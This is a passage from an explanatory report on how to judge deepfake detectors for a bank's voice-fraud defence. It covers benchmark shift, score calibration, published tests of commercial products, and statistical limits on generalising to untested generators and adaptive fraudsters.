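Other researchers have tried to find out what goes wrong when a detector moves to another collection. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, asked whether the fakes in the second collection are harder to detect or merely different. For a detector trained on collection A and tested on collection B, they split the rise in EER into two parts:

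hardness = EER on B after training on B − EER on A after training on A

difference = EER on B after training on A − EER on B after training on B

Training a detector on B will fix its poor performance there if B is only different, but not if B is simply harder.

Müller and colleagues trained four detectors on ASVspoof 2019. The one based on wav2vec 2.0 had an equal error rate 30.3 percentage points higher on the In-the-Wild dataset than on the 2019 data. Differences between the two datasets accounted for 30.2 points of that gap, and the greater difficulty of In-the-Wild accounted for 0.1. The other three detectors showed the same pattern.

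Their result for the 2021 telephone task matters even more for a buyer, because it shows that a detector's error rate can rise sharply without any new generator. That collection reuses the attacks from 2019 and mainly changes how the audio is transmitted, yet the same detector's EER still rose by 11.8 points, of which 11.2 were due to difference. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) reports a comparable rise for AASIST, from an EER of 0.83% on the 2019 collection to 17.39% on the telephone task.

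A hardness close to zero could mean that a detector learned quirks of the collection that have nothing to do with fake speech. Müller and colleagues split each collection at random, so each detector trained on the same kinds of fake it was tested on. In a well-known example of such a quirk, the genuine recordings in the 2019 material often have long silences at the beginning and end, while fakes from text-to-speech programs do not. When the organisers of the 2021 contest removed the silences from a hidden part of the telephone test, the ten best systems did substantially worse, especially on text-to-speech fakes.

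The ASVspoof 5 organisers looked for such shortcuts and found that some generators set the loudest point of every file to the same level. They reduced this and similar differences in the development and evaluation sets but left them in the training set. A buyer's own collection can have the same problem. If Northmere's staff start each fake at the first word, while genuine customers pause before speaking, a product that flags abrupt starts as fake will do well in the bank's test but fail against a fraudster who waits a second before speaking.

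Detectors can nevertheless perform much worse when only the generator changes. In *TwinShift*, Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained four detectors on fakes from a single generator, then changed the speakers and the generator separately. All the speakers came from the same source collection.

| | Same speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| New generator | 39.6% | 54.8% |

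These are average EERs. The new generator raised error rates far more than the new speakers did, which is evidence that differences between collections are not the only cause. But the detectors were small by current standards and had been trained on only one generator and 50 speakers. The ASVspoof 5 teams trained on at least eight attacks and 400 speakers, and the best open entries also used foundation models, which probably explains why new attacks raised their error rates much less.

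A larger experiment in the same work suggests the opposite. Hong and colleagues built six sets of recordings, each with its own generator and speakers. Three sets drew their genuine speech from the same two collections. Detectors trained on one of these and tested on another had an average EER of about 4%, although both the generator and the speakers were new. On the other three sets, whose genuine speech came from elsewhere, the same detectors averaged about 53%, worse than guessing. The comparison is confounded because the generators in the first three sets used built-in voices, while those in the other three cloned the speakers. Still, the results make it unlikely that a new generator is always the main problem.

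The experiments suggest that a detector's accuracy depends partly on which generators made the fakes and partly on who gathered the test material and how. If Northmere used 50 generators instead of five, it would still have only one collection, because the same staff would choose the scripts, prepare the files and play them down the same lines. The results would cover more generators but still would not reveal any trait that all the fakes shared.

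### A good ranking with an unusable threshold

ASVspoof 5 was the first contest in the series to measure how detectors perform at a threshold fixed in advance. The two open entries below rank recordings about equally well, but their actual DCFs are very different.

| Entry | EER | Minimum DCF | Actual DCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T27 | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 |

T45 won on the minimum DCF. At the fixed threshold, it accepted every recording, including all the fakes, and T27 lost little.

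The cause was the scale of the scores. The organisers' threshold is meant for scores that are log-likelihood ratios. Such a score is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if it is genuine than if it is fake, so a score of 0 means it is equally probable either way. With β = 1.9, accepting recordings that score above −ln 1.9, or about −0.64, minimises the expected cost. T45's scores all lay between 0 and 1, like probabilities, so all were above the threshold.

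To correct the scale, the organisers replaced each score *y* with ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)), which converts a probability into the logarithm of the odds. On the new scale, the threshold of −0.64 corresponds to an original score of about 0.345. T45's costs fell sharply, while its EER and minimum DCF stayed the same. T27's team had already calibrated its scores with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

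This evidence does not show that T45 is a bad detector. The rules encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but did not require them, and submitting them did not improve a team's ranking. Many teams ignored this advice, and 15 of the 34 open results in the 2024 summary, including three of the top four, had an actual DCF of 1 or more. A bank that installed one of these systems with the organisers' threshold would have gained nothing from it.

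The organisers also report the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which measures the scores without depending on one threshold. It is closely related to the log loss that decided the DFDC. It gives genuine recordings and fakes equal weight, and a detector that provides no information scores 1, where the log loss would be 0.693. T27 scored 0.19 and T45 scored 0.79. A buyer can calculate this measure for any vendor that supplies its scores and not just verdicts of "real" or "fake".

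Poor calibration is much easier to correct than poor ranking, which may take a new model and new training data to fix. A buyer who looked only at the actual DCF would have rejected T45 for a fault that a simple formula largely removes. The evidence that T27 is well calibrated comes only from the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, because the organisers published only EERs for the other collections.

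## What tests of commercial detectors have found

Most entries in the DFDC and ASVspoof were research systems, whereas Northmere will choose among products on sale. Outside evaluators have tested a few dozen detection products and free online tools since 2024. The best did well on some collections, but many missed a large share of the fakes at their default thresholds, which was not always apparent from their accuracy figures. Too few named products appear in more than one test to show whether a good result on one collection predicts a good result on another.

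### Fakes that people found online

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 detection models from seven companies, including Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop. The test collection held 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024 on 88 websites and in 52 languages. The files came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service for checking suspicious media, and from posts on X that other X users had flagged. The companies had not seen the files. The evaluators used the product versions available in December 2024, ran every model on part of the collection, and ran the best three for each medium on all of it.

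| Medium | Models tested | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 6 | 78% | 66% | 59% |
| Audio | 8 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Images | 8 | 86% | 82% | 77% |

The main text gives 82% as the best image result, and the 86% appears only in the supplement. The 82% model had a slightly higher AUC (0.90 against 0.88), which may explain the choice. That model missed 29% of the fakes and, judging by its precision, flagged only about 1% of the genuine images. The third-best video model barely beat the 53% that a program would score by calling every video genuine. Contracts with the companies prevented the evaluators from saying which product got which score, so the table shows buyers how much the products differ but not which one to buy.

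People tended to upload items they could not judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder than ordinary traffic. But some of the evaluators' choices made the task easier, such as leaving a file out of a model's score when the model could not process it.

The audio labels are a bigger problem for a bank. When the origin of a recording remained unclear, the labellers called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. Fakes that commercial detectors tend to miss were therefore less likely to be labelled fake. Chandra and colleagues think this probably explains the strong audio results, so the 89% audio score is the least trustworthy of the three best scores.

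Free research detectors did much worse. Their AUC was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the datasets their developers had used. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises this as a loss of roughly half their AUC, but a detector that falls from 1.0 to 0.5 is only guessing. The AUC of AASIST, a speech detector also used as a baseline in ASVspoof 5, fell from 1.00 to 0.43.

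### How 91% accuracy can go with an AUC of 0.53

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) name the products they tested. They collected 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents, mostly American, that had spread on social media between 2018 and September 2025. In September 2025, they ran nine commercial tools on the images and three on the videos.

| Image tool | Accuracy | AUC | Miss rate |
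|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 93.5% | 0.958 | 5.5% |
| Incode | 91.1% | 0.527 | 2.6% |
| Is It AI | 89.6% | 0.962 | 12.0% |
| AI or Not | 89.2% | 0.950 | 12.0% |
| Hive Moderation | 83.6% | 0.945 | 18.5% |
| Winston | 61.6% | 0.857 | 43.5% |
| BrandWell | 59.0% | 0.393 | 31.6% |
| Deepfake Detector | 49.6% | 0.686 | 58.5% |
| Illuminarty | 49.4% | 0.705 | 57.1% |
| Answering "fake" every time | 86.2% | 0.500 | 0% |

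Incode has the second-highest accuracy but the second-lowest AUC. Both figures can be correct because of the mix of images and because Incode did not score every image.

The study's text gives 214 fake and 18 genuine images, but the published rates are consistent with 200 and 32. With the second set of counts, a program that always answered "fake" would be right 86.2% of the time, and only four of the nine tools were more accurate than that.

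Incode's product, which was designed for identity checks, also rejects images in which it finds no face or only a very small one. Lin and colleagues calculated its results from the images it accepted but did not report how many there were. Only a few combinations of whole numbers would produce the published rates, and the most plausible is 168 images, divided as follows.

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as genuine |
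|---|---|---|
| 156 fakes | 152 | 4 |
| 12 genuine images | 11 | 1 |

The product correctly classified 152 of the 156 fake images and 1 of the 12 real ones. This gives an accuracy of 91.07% and a miss rate of 2.56%, both matching the published figures, but a false alarm rate of 92%. Labeling all 168 images "fake" would have been 92.9% accurate, slightly better than the product.

The AUC exposes the problem because it does not depend on the mix of fake and genuine images. The fake had the more suspicious score in only about 53% of the 1,872 fake-genuine pairs. If the inferred counts are right, Incode also declined 44 fakes and 20 genuine images. It caught 76% of all fakes in the collection and gave a correct verdict on 66% of all images.

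These results don't show that Incode is a poor product for its intended use, because political pictures from social media differ greatly from the selfies that customers take for an identity check. With only 12 genuine images, the AUC is also very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.69. The result is still a reason for a buyer to ask any vendor who quotes an accuracy figure how many files of each kind the product scored and how many it refused.

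The labels may also have made some tools look worse than they are. The study counts memes, cartoons and ordinary photo edits as fake, so a tool built to recognise AI-generated images could correctly find no AI in a picture and still be marked as having missed a fake.

All three video tools were less accurate than answering "fake" every time, which would have scored 81.5%. Hive had the lowest accuracy, 44.5%, but the highest AUC, 0.780. It missed 66% of the fakes, and the published rates imply that it flagged only 3 of 32 genuine videos. These figures contradict the study's text, which says that Hive tended to call real videos fake. AI or Not missed 17% of the fakes but flagged 19 of the 32 genuine videos. Which of the two suits a buyer depends on how much harm a missed fake or a false alarm would do.

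### Default thresholds that let fakes through

Other products have also ranked images well but missed a large share of the fakes. For *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) picked 100 images they expected to be difficult and sent them to five commercial services. The 79 fakes among them include face swaps, stills from the video generators Sora and Veo, and real photographs partly altered with a phone's AI editor.

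| Service | AUC | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.979 | 96% | 1 of 78 | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 0.890 | 85% | 13 of 79 | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 0.923 | 49% | 51 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Hive AI | 0.900 | 45% | 55 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 0.702 | 41% | 59 of 79 | 0 of 21 |

TruthScan's scores ranked the images better than Reality Defender's did, but TruthScan missed almost four times as many fakes. Its threshold was too high for these images, and a customer who received the scores could set a lower one. The same is true of Hive. Sightengine's lower AUC suggests that a new threshold would help it less.

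Deshmukh and colleagues rank the services by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is high only if a detector does well on both fakes and genuine files. It is

(fakes caught × genuine passed − fakes missed × genuine flagged) ÷ √(all flagged × all passed × all fakes × all genuine).

Reality Defender's MCC is (66 × 19 − 13 × 2) ÷ √(68 × 32 × 79 × 21), or 0.65. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that always answers "fake" counts as 0. The counts inferred for Incode on the political images give 0.09, so reporting the MCC would have revealed a weakness that can't be seen from its 91% accuracy.

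The collection cannot measure false alarm rates precisely. A service that flagged none of 21 genuine images could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 16%, and the interval for Neural Defend, which flagged three, runs from about 3% to 36%. Northmere wants a rate of about 1%, so it could not choose between these services on this evidence. Of the 100 images, 78 were also very small, measuring at most 256 pixels on the longer side. The services might do better on the larger files that many customers would send.

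### Free tools, an investigator and chatbots

Free tools had similarly high miss rates. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) tested three free AI classifiers on 90 fake and 60 genuine images. FaceOnLive was right 79% of the time, Bitmind 68% and DecopyAI 66%. They missed 30% to 52% of the fakes and flagged about 8% of the genuine images as fake.

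All three tools missed all ten fake images made with HeyGen, a commercial program that produces talking avatars. A tool that catches up to about 31% of such fakes could plausibly miss all ten, so this result does not prove that the tools never detect HeyGen fakes. But any customer would want to know about it, and the overall accuracy does not reveal it.

The study also covered three forensic tools, which highlight irregularities in an image but leave the user to decide whether it is fake. On a separate set of 100 images, investigators who used these tools caught at least 83% of the fakes but wrongly judged between 30% and 62% of the genuine images to be fake. Some of the genuine images had undergone ordinary editing, which can leave traces similar to those in fakes.

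An investigator with law-enforcement experience did better than any of the classifiers on the same 150 images, judging 94% of them correctly without special software or knowledge of the answers. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time, but they disagreed on 23% to 36% of the images, depending on the classifier. The result comes from one person looking at still images, so it is weak evidence of how well other investigators would do or whether a call-centre agent could recognise a cloned voice.

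Chandra and colleagues also believe that trained analysts outperform the products. They estimate human accuracy at 90% or more, based on how often their labellers agreed with each other. Agreement is weaker evidence than a blind test because two people can make the same mistake.

General-purpose AI models gave conflicting results. On the political images, GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.966, higher than any of the nine specialised tools, and its AUC of 0.853 on the videos was also the highest. In VendorBench-100, the best of seven such models scored 0.791, below four of the five commercial services. The model versions and prompts differed, but the subject matter may also explain part of the gap. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models can look up information online, and many political fakes have been publicly debunked. No public debunking would exist for a fake call from one of Northmere's customers.

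### Whether products keep their rank

Only two companies appear by name in both the political test and VendorBench-100.

| | Political images, September 2025 | VendorBench-100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender, miss rate | 5.5% | 16.5% |
| Hive, miss rate | 18.5% | 69.6% |
| Reality Defender, AUC | 0.958 | 0.890 |
| Hive, AUC | 0.945 | 0.900 |

Reality Defender missed fewer fakes than Hive and was more accurate in both tests. Its AUC was slightly higher in the first and slightly lower in the second, but neither difference is reliable with so few genuine images. Both companies may also have changed their products between the tests, and the two studies may have used different Hive services. One pair of products is far too little evidence to show whether rankings generally hold from one test to another. Chandra and colleagues also tested both companies, but their results are anonymous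 and so cannot be added to the comparison.

Reality Defender's miss rate was three times as high on the second collection as on the first, and Hive's was almost four times as high. A buyer who had used the first test to predict losses from missed fakes would have greatly underestimated them on the second collection, even though the same product was more accurate on both.

The ranking of detectors can also change within a single collection. Rettinger and colleagues found that DecopyAI caught all ten fakes from the generator StyleGAN3, while Bitmind caught four. On ten fakes from other generators of the same broad type, DecopyAI caught three and Bitmind caught eight. These samples are small, but the results fit those of ASVspoof 5, where the ranking of the best closed entries changed from attack to attack.

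There is even less evidence on voice detectors. Chandra and colleagues tested eight commercial audio models but could not name them, and the other evaluations used only images or video. Northmere cannot use any of these studies to draw up a shortlist.

### Who ran the tests

The evaluators differ in their ties to vendors. Several of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 researchers worked at TrueMedia.org, which had partnerships with the companies whose products they tested. The political study, VendorBench-100 and the study of free tools list only university and college affiliations. Some vendors gave Lin and colleagues free access for preliminary trials, but the researchers obtained access independently for the published results. Neural Defend's first place in VendorBench-100 is stronger evidence than the audio comparison the company published itself, though the ranking is based on only 100 images and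 no audio.

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* comes from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. It tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images and found that fewer than half had an AUC above 0.60. Basic changes to the images, such as JPEG compression, could make the detectors considerably less accurate. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, most open-source detectors failed on the Sumsub benchmark. Sumsub sells a rival service, so it benefits when free detectors look weak, but it has published its code and data so others can check the result.

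### Evidence that detectors can handle new generators

Some detectors work well on generators that are new to them. In *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues describe the SAFE challenge, a 2025 contest in which 12 teams, mostly from universities, submitted detectors for AI-generated video. The organisers tested the detectors on fakes from 13 generators and genuine videos from 21 sources. They matched most of the fakes to the genuine videos by subject, so a detector could not rely on subject matter to tell them apart. The teams never saw the test videos. During the contest they received scores for six of the generators, identified only by code names, and the organisers held back the other seven.

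The leading team, from the University of Naples, trained its detector on fakes from four older generators, none of which was in the test, and reached an AUC of 0.93. A team from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea trained on fakes from a single generator and reached 0.88. Both did much better than the small speech detectors that Hong and colleagues trained on one generator. Most of the leading teams built their detectors on image foundation models. Many also passed genuine images or videos through part of a generator and used the copies as fakes, which trained the detectors to pick up traces of generation instead of differences in subject.

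The top five teams had an average AUC of 0.94 on the six generators for which they got feedback and 0.84 on the seven that the organisers kept back. This gap probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the second group included unusual material, such as avatars driven by speech and simulated indoor scenes. That group also contained both the easiest of the 13 generators, Runway Gen-4 Turbo, on which the teams averaged 0.98, and the hardest, on which they averaged 0.75. Newness alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a detector will handle a generator.

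Ordinary processing was a more consistent problem. In a second task, the organisers applied 14 common changes to some of the videos, and every change lowered the top five teams' average AUC. The average fell from 0.88 on unaltered videos to 0.77 after compression with the widely used H.264 format, and to 0.62 when the organisers filmed the videos from a screen. Even on unaltered videos, the leading detector missed 16% of fakes and flagged 12% of genuine videos as fake, and no entry worked well at a false alarm rate below 1%.

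TalkingHeadBench, a benchmark of fake videos of people speaking, found that some detectors were nearly perfect on a commercial generator that was new to them. Researchers retuned a simple baseline and reached 81% accuracy on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, compared with the 82% that the study's main text reports for the best commercial tool. The retrained free image models in the original study stayed below 70%, so part of their apparent weakness came from how the evaluators had set them up.

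Training data also account for much of the difference between free detectors and commercial products. Chandra and colleagues retrained the free models on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest. The best audio model then reached 86% and the best video model 75%, each three percentage points behind the best commercial product. The comparison somewhat favours the free models, because they had trained on material gathered in the same way as the test files, while the vendors had seen none of it. Even after retraining, the audio models were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music and missed more of the fakes among them, which matters to a bank whose callers may have a radio on.

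## Stating which future attacks the test should predict

Published tests name almost no voice products, so Northmere has to rely mainly on its own collection. No test can confirm a claim as vague as "product A works." To make it testable, the bank has to state which fakes the claim covers, over what period, and what the attackers know and can do. The bank might want to make any of the following claims about product A's miss rate.

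| Claim | Fakes covered | Period | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested tools | Made with the five tools in equal numbers | Month of the test | The bank's own staff |
| Ordinary fraud | All cloned-voice calls to the bank | Next 12 months | Uses popular tools and ignores the detector |
| Determined fraud | All cloned-voice calls to the bank | Next 12 months | Tries tools until one gets through |

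The collection directly supports only the claim about the tested tools, with a miss rate of about 8% to 13% at the 0.7 threshold. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for tests of language models, between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, so two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. Similarly, product A could clearly beat product B on five tools without giving the bank good evidence that it is better on voice-cloning tools in general.

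### The share of attacks from untested tools

For the ordinary-fraud claim, let *u* be the share of future fakes that come from generators absent from the collection. Let *m* be the measured miss rate, and assume for now that it still holds for the other fakes. If the detector misses a share *q* of the fakes from absent generators, then

overall miss rate = (1 − *u*) × *m* + *u* × *q*.

The bank's test contains no information about *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two values gives the limits:

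(1 − *u*) × *m* ≤ overall miss rate ≤ (1 − *u*) × *m* + *u*.

Suppose Northmere lowers the threshold until product A misses 3% of its fakes, and 40% of next year's fakes come from other tools. The overall miss rate then lies between 1.8% and 41.8%. The gap between these limits always equals *u*, the share of fakes from other tools, so testing more fakes from the same five tools hardly helps.

| Fakes tested | 95% interval for *m* | Limits for the overall miss rate |
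|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8% to 4.9% | 1.1% to 42.9% |
| 5,000 | 2.6% to 3.5% | 1.5% to 42.1% |
| Unlimited | exactly 3% | 1.8% to 41.8% |

The bank can also start from the miss rate it needs. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% when *m* is 3%, it needs *u* to be no higher than 7.2%, so about 93% of future fakes would have to come from the five tools. The limit on *u* also limits how far ahead the test can predict. If 4% of the fraud that still uses tested tools moves to other tools each month, *u* passes 7.2% during the second month and reaches 39% after a year. The 4% is invented, and Northmere would find the real figure hard to estimate because it can examine only the fakes it catches.

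The upper limit is pessimistic because it assumes that product A misses every fake from an untested tool. Its vendor may have trained it on many of those tools. The new detector in *UniGADD* stayed accurate even on generators left out of its training, and did better on them than earlier methods. If product A missed 30% of the fakes from untested tools, its overall miss rate would be 13.8%. The bank may use such a figure but should label it an assumption, since its own test did not produce it.

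In another respect the limits are too narrow, because even the tested tools may have a miss rate other than *m* in actual use. An average of 3% could come from five tools with miss rates of 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 8%. If everyone who uses a tested tool picks the one with the 8% miss rate, the upper limit rises to 44.8%.

A more general theory does not remove the problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved limits on the error of a classifier that meets data from a different source. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their main result is

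error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ × divergence + λ.

Two classifiers of a given type may disagree more often on the old data than on the new, or less often. Half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair of classifiers of that type. λ is the lowest total error on old and new data that a single classifier of that type can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier of that type does well on both, so a good score on the old data offers little reassurance about the new.

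An evaluator can estimate the divergence without knowing which files are fake, but needs samples from both sources. Northmere can compare this month's genuine calls with last year's. It has no sample of next year's fakes, so it cannot estimate the divergence for the miss rate.

Ben-David and colleagues also give a cruder limit that replaces the divergence with a measure covering every possible difference between the two sources. If 40% of the fakes come from new tools, that measure can be as high as 0.8, and the limit on the miss rate is then 3% + 80% = 83%. The simple calculation above gives a tighter limit, 41.8%, because it accounts for the 60% of fakes that have not changed.

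### Why generators count for more than files

Northmere could try to learn about untested tools by treating its five tools as a sample of all those that fraudsters might use. The sample size is then much closer to five than to 500, because fakes from one tool share the same flaws and a detector tends to catch most of them or miss most of them.

Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions are about the same passage. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that if the scores within such a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the grouping, the standard error of a model's score was about three times as large as the usual formula gave, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

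Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this. With *n* fakes in total, *c* from each generator, and a correlation ρ between the results for two fakes from the same generator,

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*c* − 1) × ρ).

The denominator comes from the variance of an average, which adds up how much each file's result varies together with every other file's. Each file contributes 1 for itself, ρ for each of the *c* − 1 other files from its generator, and 0 for each file from other generators. The variance is therefore 1 + (*c* − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated files. Here are some results for ρ = 0.3.

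| Fakes | Generators | Fakes from each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 100 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 500 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 149 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 163 |

The effective size cannot exceed the number of generators divided by ρ, however many files the bank makes. With five generators, that limit is about 17. A thousand fakes from 50 generators have an effective size more than four times that of 5,000 fakes from ten.

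The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption, but a plausible one. For the detector described earlier, which missed 2, 3, 4, 6 and 35 of 100 fakes from each of five tools, ρ is about 0.2. A buyer can calculate ρ from its own results, though an estimate from five tools is very rough.

At the 0.7 threshold, product A missed 50 of 500 fakes. The interval for its miss rate runs from about 2.5% to 33% with an effective sample of 16, or from 8% to 13% if the files are treated as unrelated. Either interval can be right, depending on which attacks the bank wants the test to predict. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that whether to adjust depends on the design of the study, such as how the researchers drew their sample. The bank needs to adjust if its five tools stand for a larger population of tools, but not if it cares only about those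 five. The false alarm rate is unaffected, since Northmere drew its genuine calls at random and each came from a different customer.

With so few generators, even the wider interval is only approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the standard adjustment for grouped questions gives unreliable intervals when data points are few, and that a Bayesian model of the groups does better.

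Experiments on training detectors also suggest that extra fakes from the same generator add little. Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, trained speech detectors on fakes from up to 16 generators and tested them on ten outside collections. Detectors performed best overall when trained on all 16 generators with only 2,500 fakes from each, a sixteenth of what was available. In a later experiment that pooled many datasets, training on all 6,400 hours gave an average EER of 3.29%. Keeping at most 100 fakes from each combination of generator and source recordings cut the data to 40 hours but raised the EER only to 3.43%. Findings about training may not apply to a buyer's testing, but both results fit the idea that fakes from one generator largely repeat each other.

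### What follows if no generator defeats the detector

A buyer may prefer to count generators instead of files. Say that a generator defeats the detector if more than half of its fakes get through. If a share *s* of all generators would do so, the chance that *k* generators picked at random include none of them is (1 − *s*)^*k*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *s* that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

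This gives a limit of 45% for five generators, 26% for ten and 6% for 50. A detector could therefore pass on all five of the bank's generators even if almost half of all generators defeat it. If one generator defeats the detector, the limit rises to 39% for ten generators and 9% for 50.

Medical researchers face the same question when a drug trial records no side effects. They often use the rule of three, which approximates the upper limit as 3/*k* for samples above 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this rule, warns that seeing no events does not show there is no risk, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a detector, the corresponding check is whether the bank tested enough fakes from each generator to notice a defeat.

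Twenty fakes from each generator are usually enough. Suppose the bank counts six or more misses out of 20 as a defeat. It will fail to count a generator with a true miss rate of 50% as a defeat only about 2% of the time, and will wrongly count one with a true miss rate of 10% about 1% of the time. Generators with miss rates in between are harder to classify, but the bank would learn more from 50 generators with 20 fakes each than from ten with 500 each.

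These limits hold only if the tested generators resemble the future ones, as two random samples from the same pool would. Northmere's staff picked tools they had heard of, and nobody can sample tools that don't exist yet.

How much a new generator differs from the tested ones also matters. *VIGIL* (2026) describes an image test with five levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the fakes come from the generators used in training, such as StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4, but show different people. At the hardest level, they come from systems that work on other principles, including the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3. Existing detectors fell further behind as the difficulty increased.

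Counting generators can therefore overstate the variety of a collection. Many speech generators share a vocoder. If the bank's 50 generators use only five vocoders, and the detector's success depends entirely on the vocoder, the bank has in effect tested only five cases and the upper limit goes back to 45%.

### When the attacker chooses the generator

The calculations so far treat a fraudster's tool as a random draw, but the determined-fraud claim is about someone who tries one tool after another until one gets through. If a share *s* of generators defeats the detector, and each does so independently, the chance of finding at least one in *t* tries is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*t*.

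The rows below show the highest share of defeating generators that is compatible with a clean test, and what that share would mean for an attacker who can see the outcome of each try.

| Generators tested, none defeating | Upper limit on *s* | Chance of success in 5 tries | In 20 tries | In 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 27% | 71% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |

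A bank that tested 50 generators without a defeat could still face a 71% chance that a fraudster who tries 20 generators will find one that works. That figure assumes the worst case the test leaves open, in which 6% of generators defeat the detector, and the true share may be well below that. Even so, a low average miss rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker. Once he finds a generator that works, he can use it on every later call, and the detector's success against the other 94% no longer matters.

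Real attempts are not independent. If a fraudster tries several tools that use the same vocoder, they may all fail together, which lowers his chances. He might also start with tools that others have recommended, which raises them. He may need several calls to be sure a tool works, because even one that the detector misses only 3% of the time sometimes gets through by luck. The bank can influence the number of tries, for instance by blocking accounts after suspicious calls or hiding the detector's verdict from the caller. A claim about determined fraud should therefore state how many attempts it assumes.

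It should also state what a success is worth to the attacker. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message has a cost for the spammer. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get the message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than he gains by getting through. A message altered so much that it no longer sells anything is useless to him, just as a cloned voice is useless if its distortion makes the call-centre agent suspicious.

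A buyer can use this reasoning to estimate the cost of the search. Suppose each attempt with a new tool costs a fraudster $50 in fees and time, and 6% of tools defeat product A. He needs about 17 attempts on average, which cost about $830, so the search is profitable if he expects to steal more than that. Such a detector might deter fraudsters who steal small sums but not those seeking large transfers.

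Dalvi and colleagues also explain that ordinary methods for changing data are not enough, because they allow the data to change over time but not "to be a function of the classifier itself". Their own calculation assumes that the spammer and the filter's owner know everything about each other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call this assumption unrealistic and study attackers who must first find out how a classifier behaves. They give efficient methods for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, a simple type that adds up weighted features, and demonstrate them on real spam data. Not knowing how the classifier behaves therefore delays an attacker but may not stop him. A modern voice detector is far more complex than a linear classifier, but a fraudster needs only one tool that works, not a reconstruction of the detector.

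### A test on data that the product will change

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a broader class of cases, in which acting on a prediction changes the thing predicted. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A 2023 review with the same main title notes that predictions, such as traffic forecasts, can also defeat themselves. A detector's low miss rate on a popular tool can defeat itself too, by giving fraudsters a reason to abandon that tool.

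To describe this, Perdomo and colleagues write *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using model θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on its own distribution:

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from *D*(θ).

Northmere measured something else. It compared the products on one set of fakes, whereas in use each would face the attacks that it provokes.

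A change in which tools fraudsters use can reverse the ranking of two products. Suppose a bank tests products A and B on fakes from five tools. Product A misses 1% of the fakes from each of four tools and 11% from the fifth, an average of 3%, while product B misses 6% from each. Product A has half the miss rate of product B in the test. If fraudsters then learn to use only the tool that works best, product A misses 11% and product B still misses 6%. The bank could have calculated these rates from separate results for each tool, but it can't do so for tools it hasn't tested.

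Vendors usually respond to new attacks by retraining their detectors. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a model that is the best available for the data it produces, provided that the loss function has certain mathematical properties and the data change little enough when the model changes. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle.

Fraud does not fit the theory's conditions well. A slight change to a detector could change the data greatly by making one tool fail and sending every fraudster to another. The theory also assumes that using the same model at two different times would produce the same data, but new generators keep appearing. Even a model that has settled may perform poorly, because the best response to current attacks can still miss many of them. A vendor's promise of regular updates is valuable, but it does not guarantee the bank that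 the miss rate will return to 3%.

### When old scores do predict new ones

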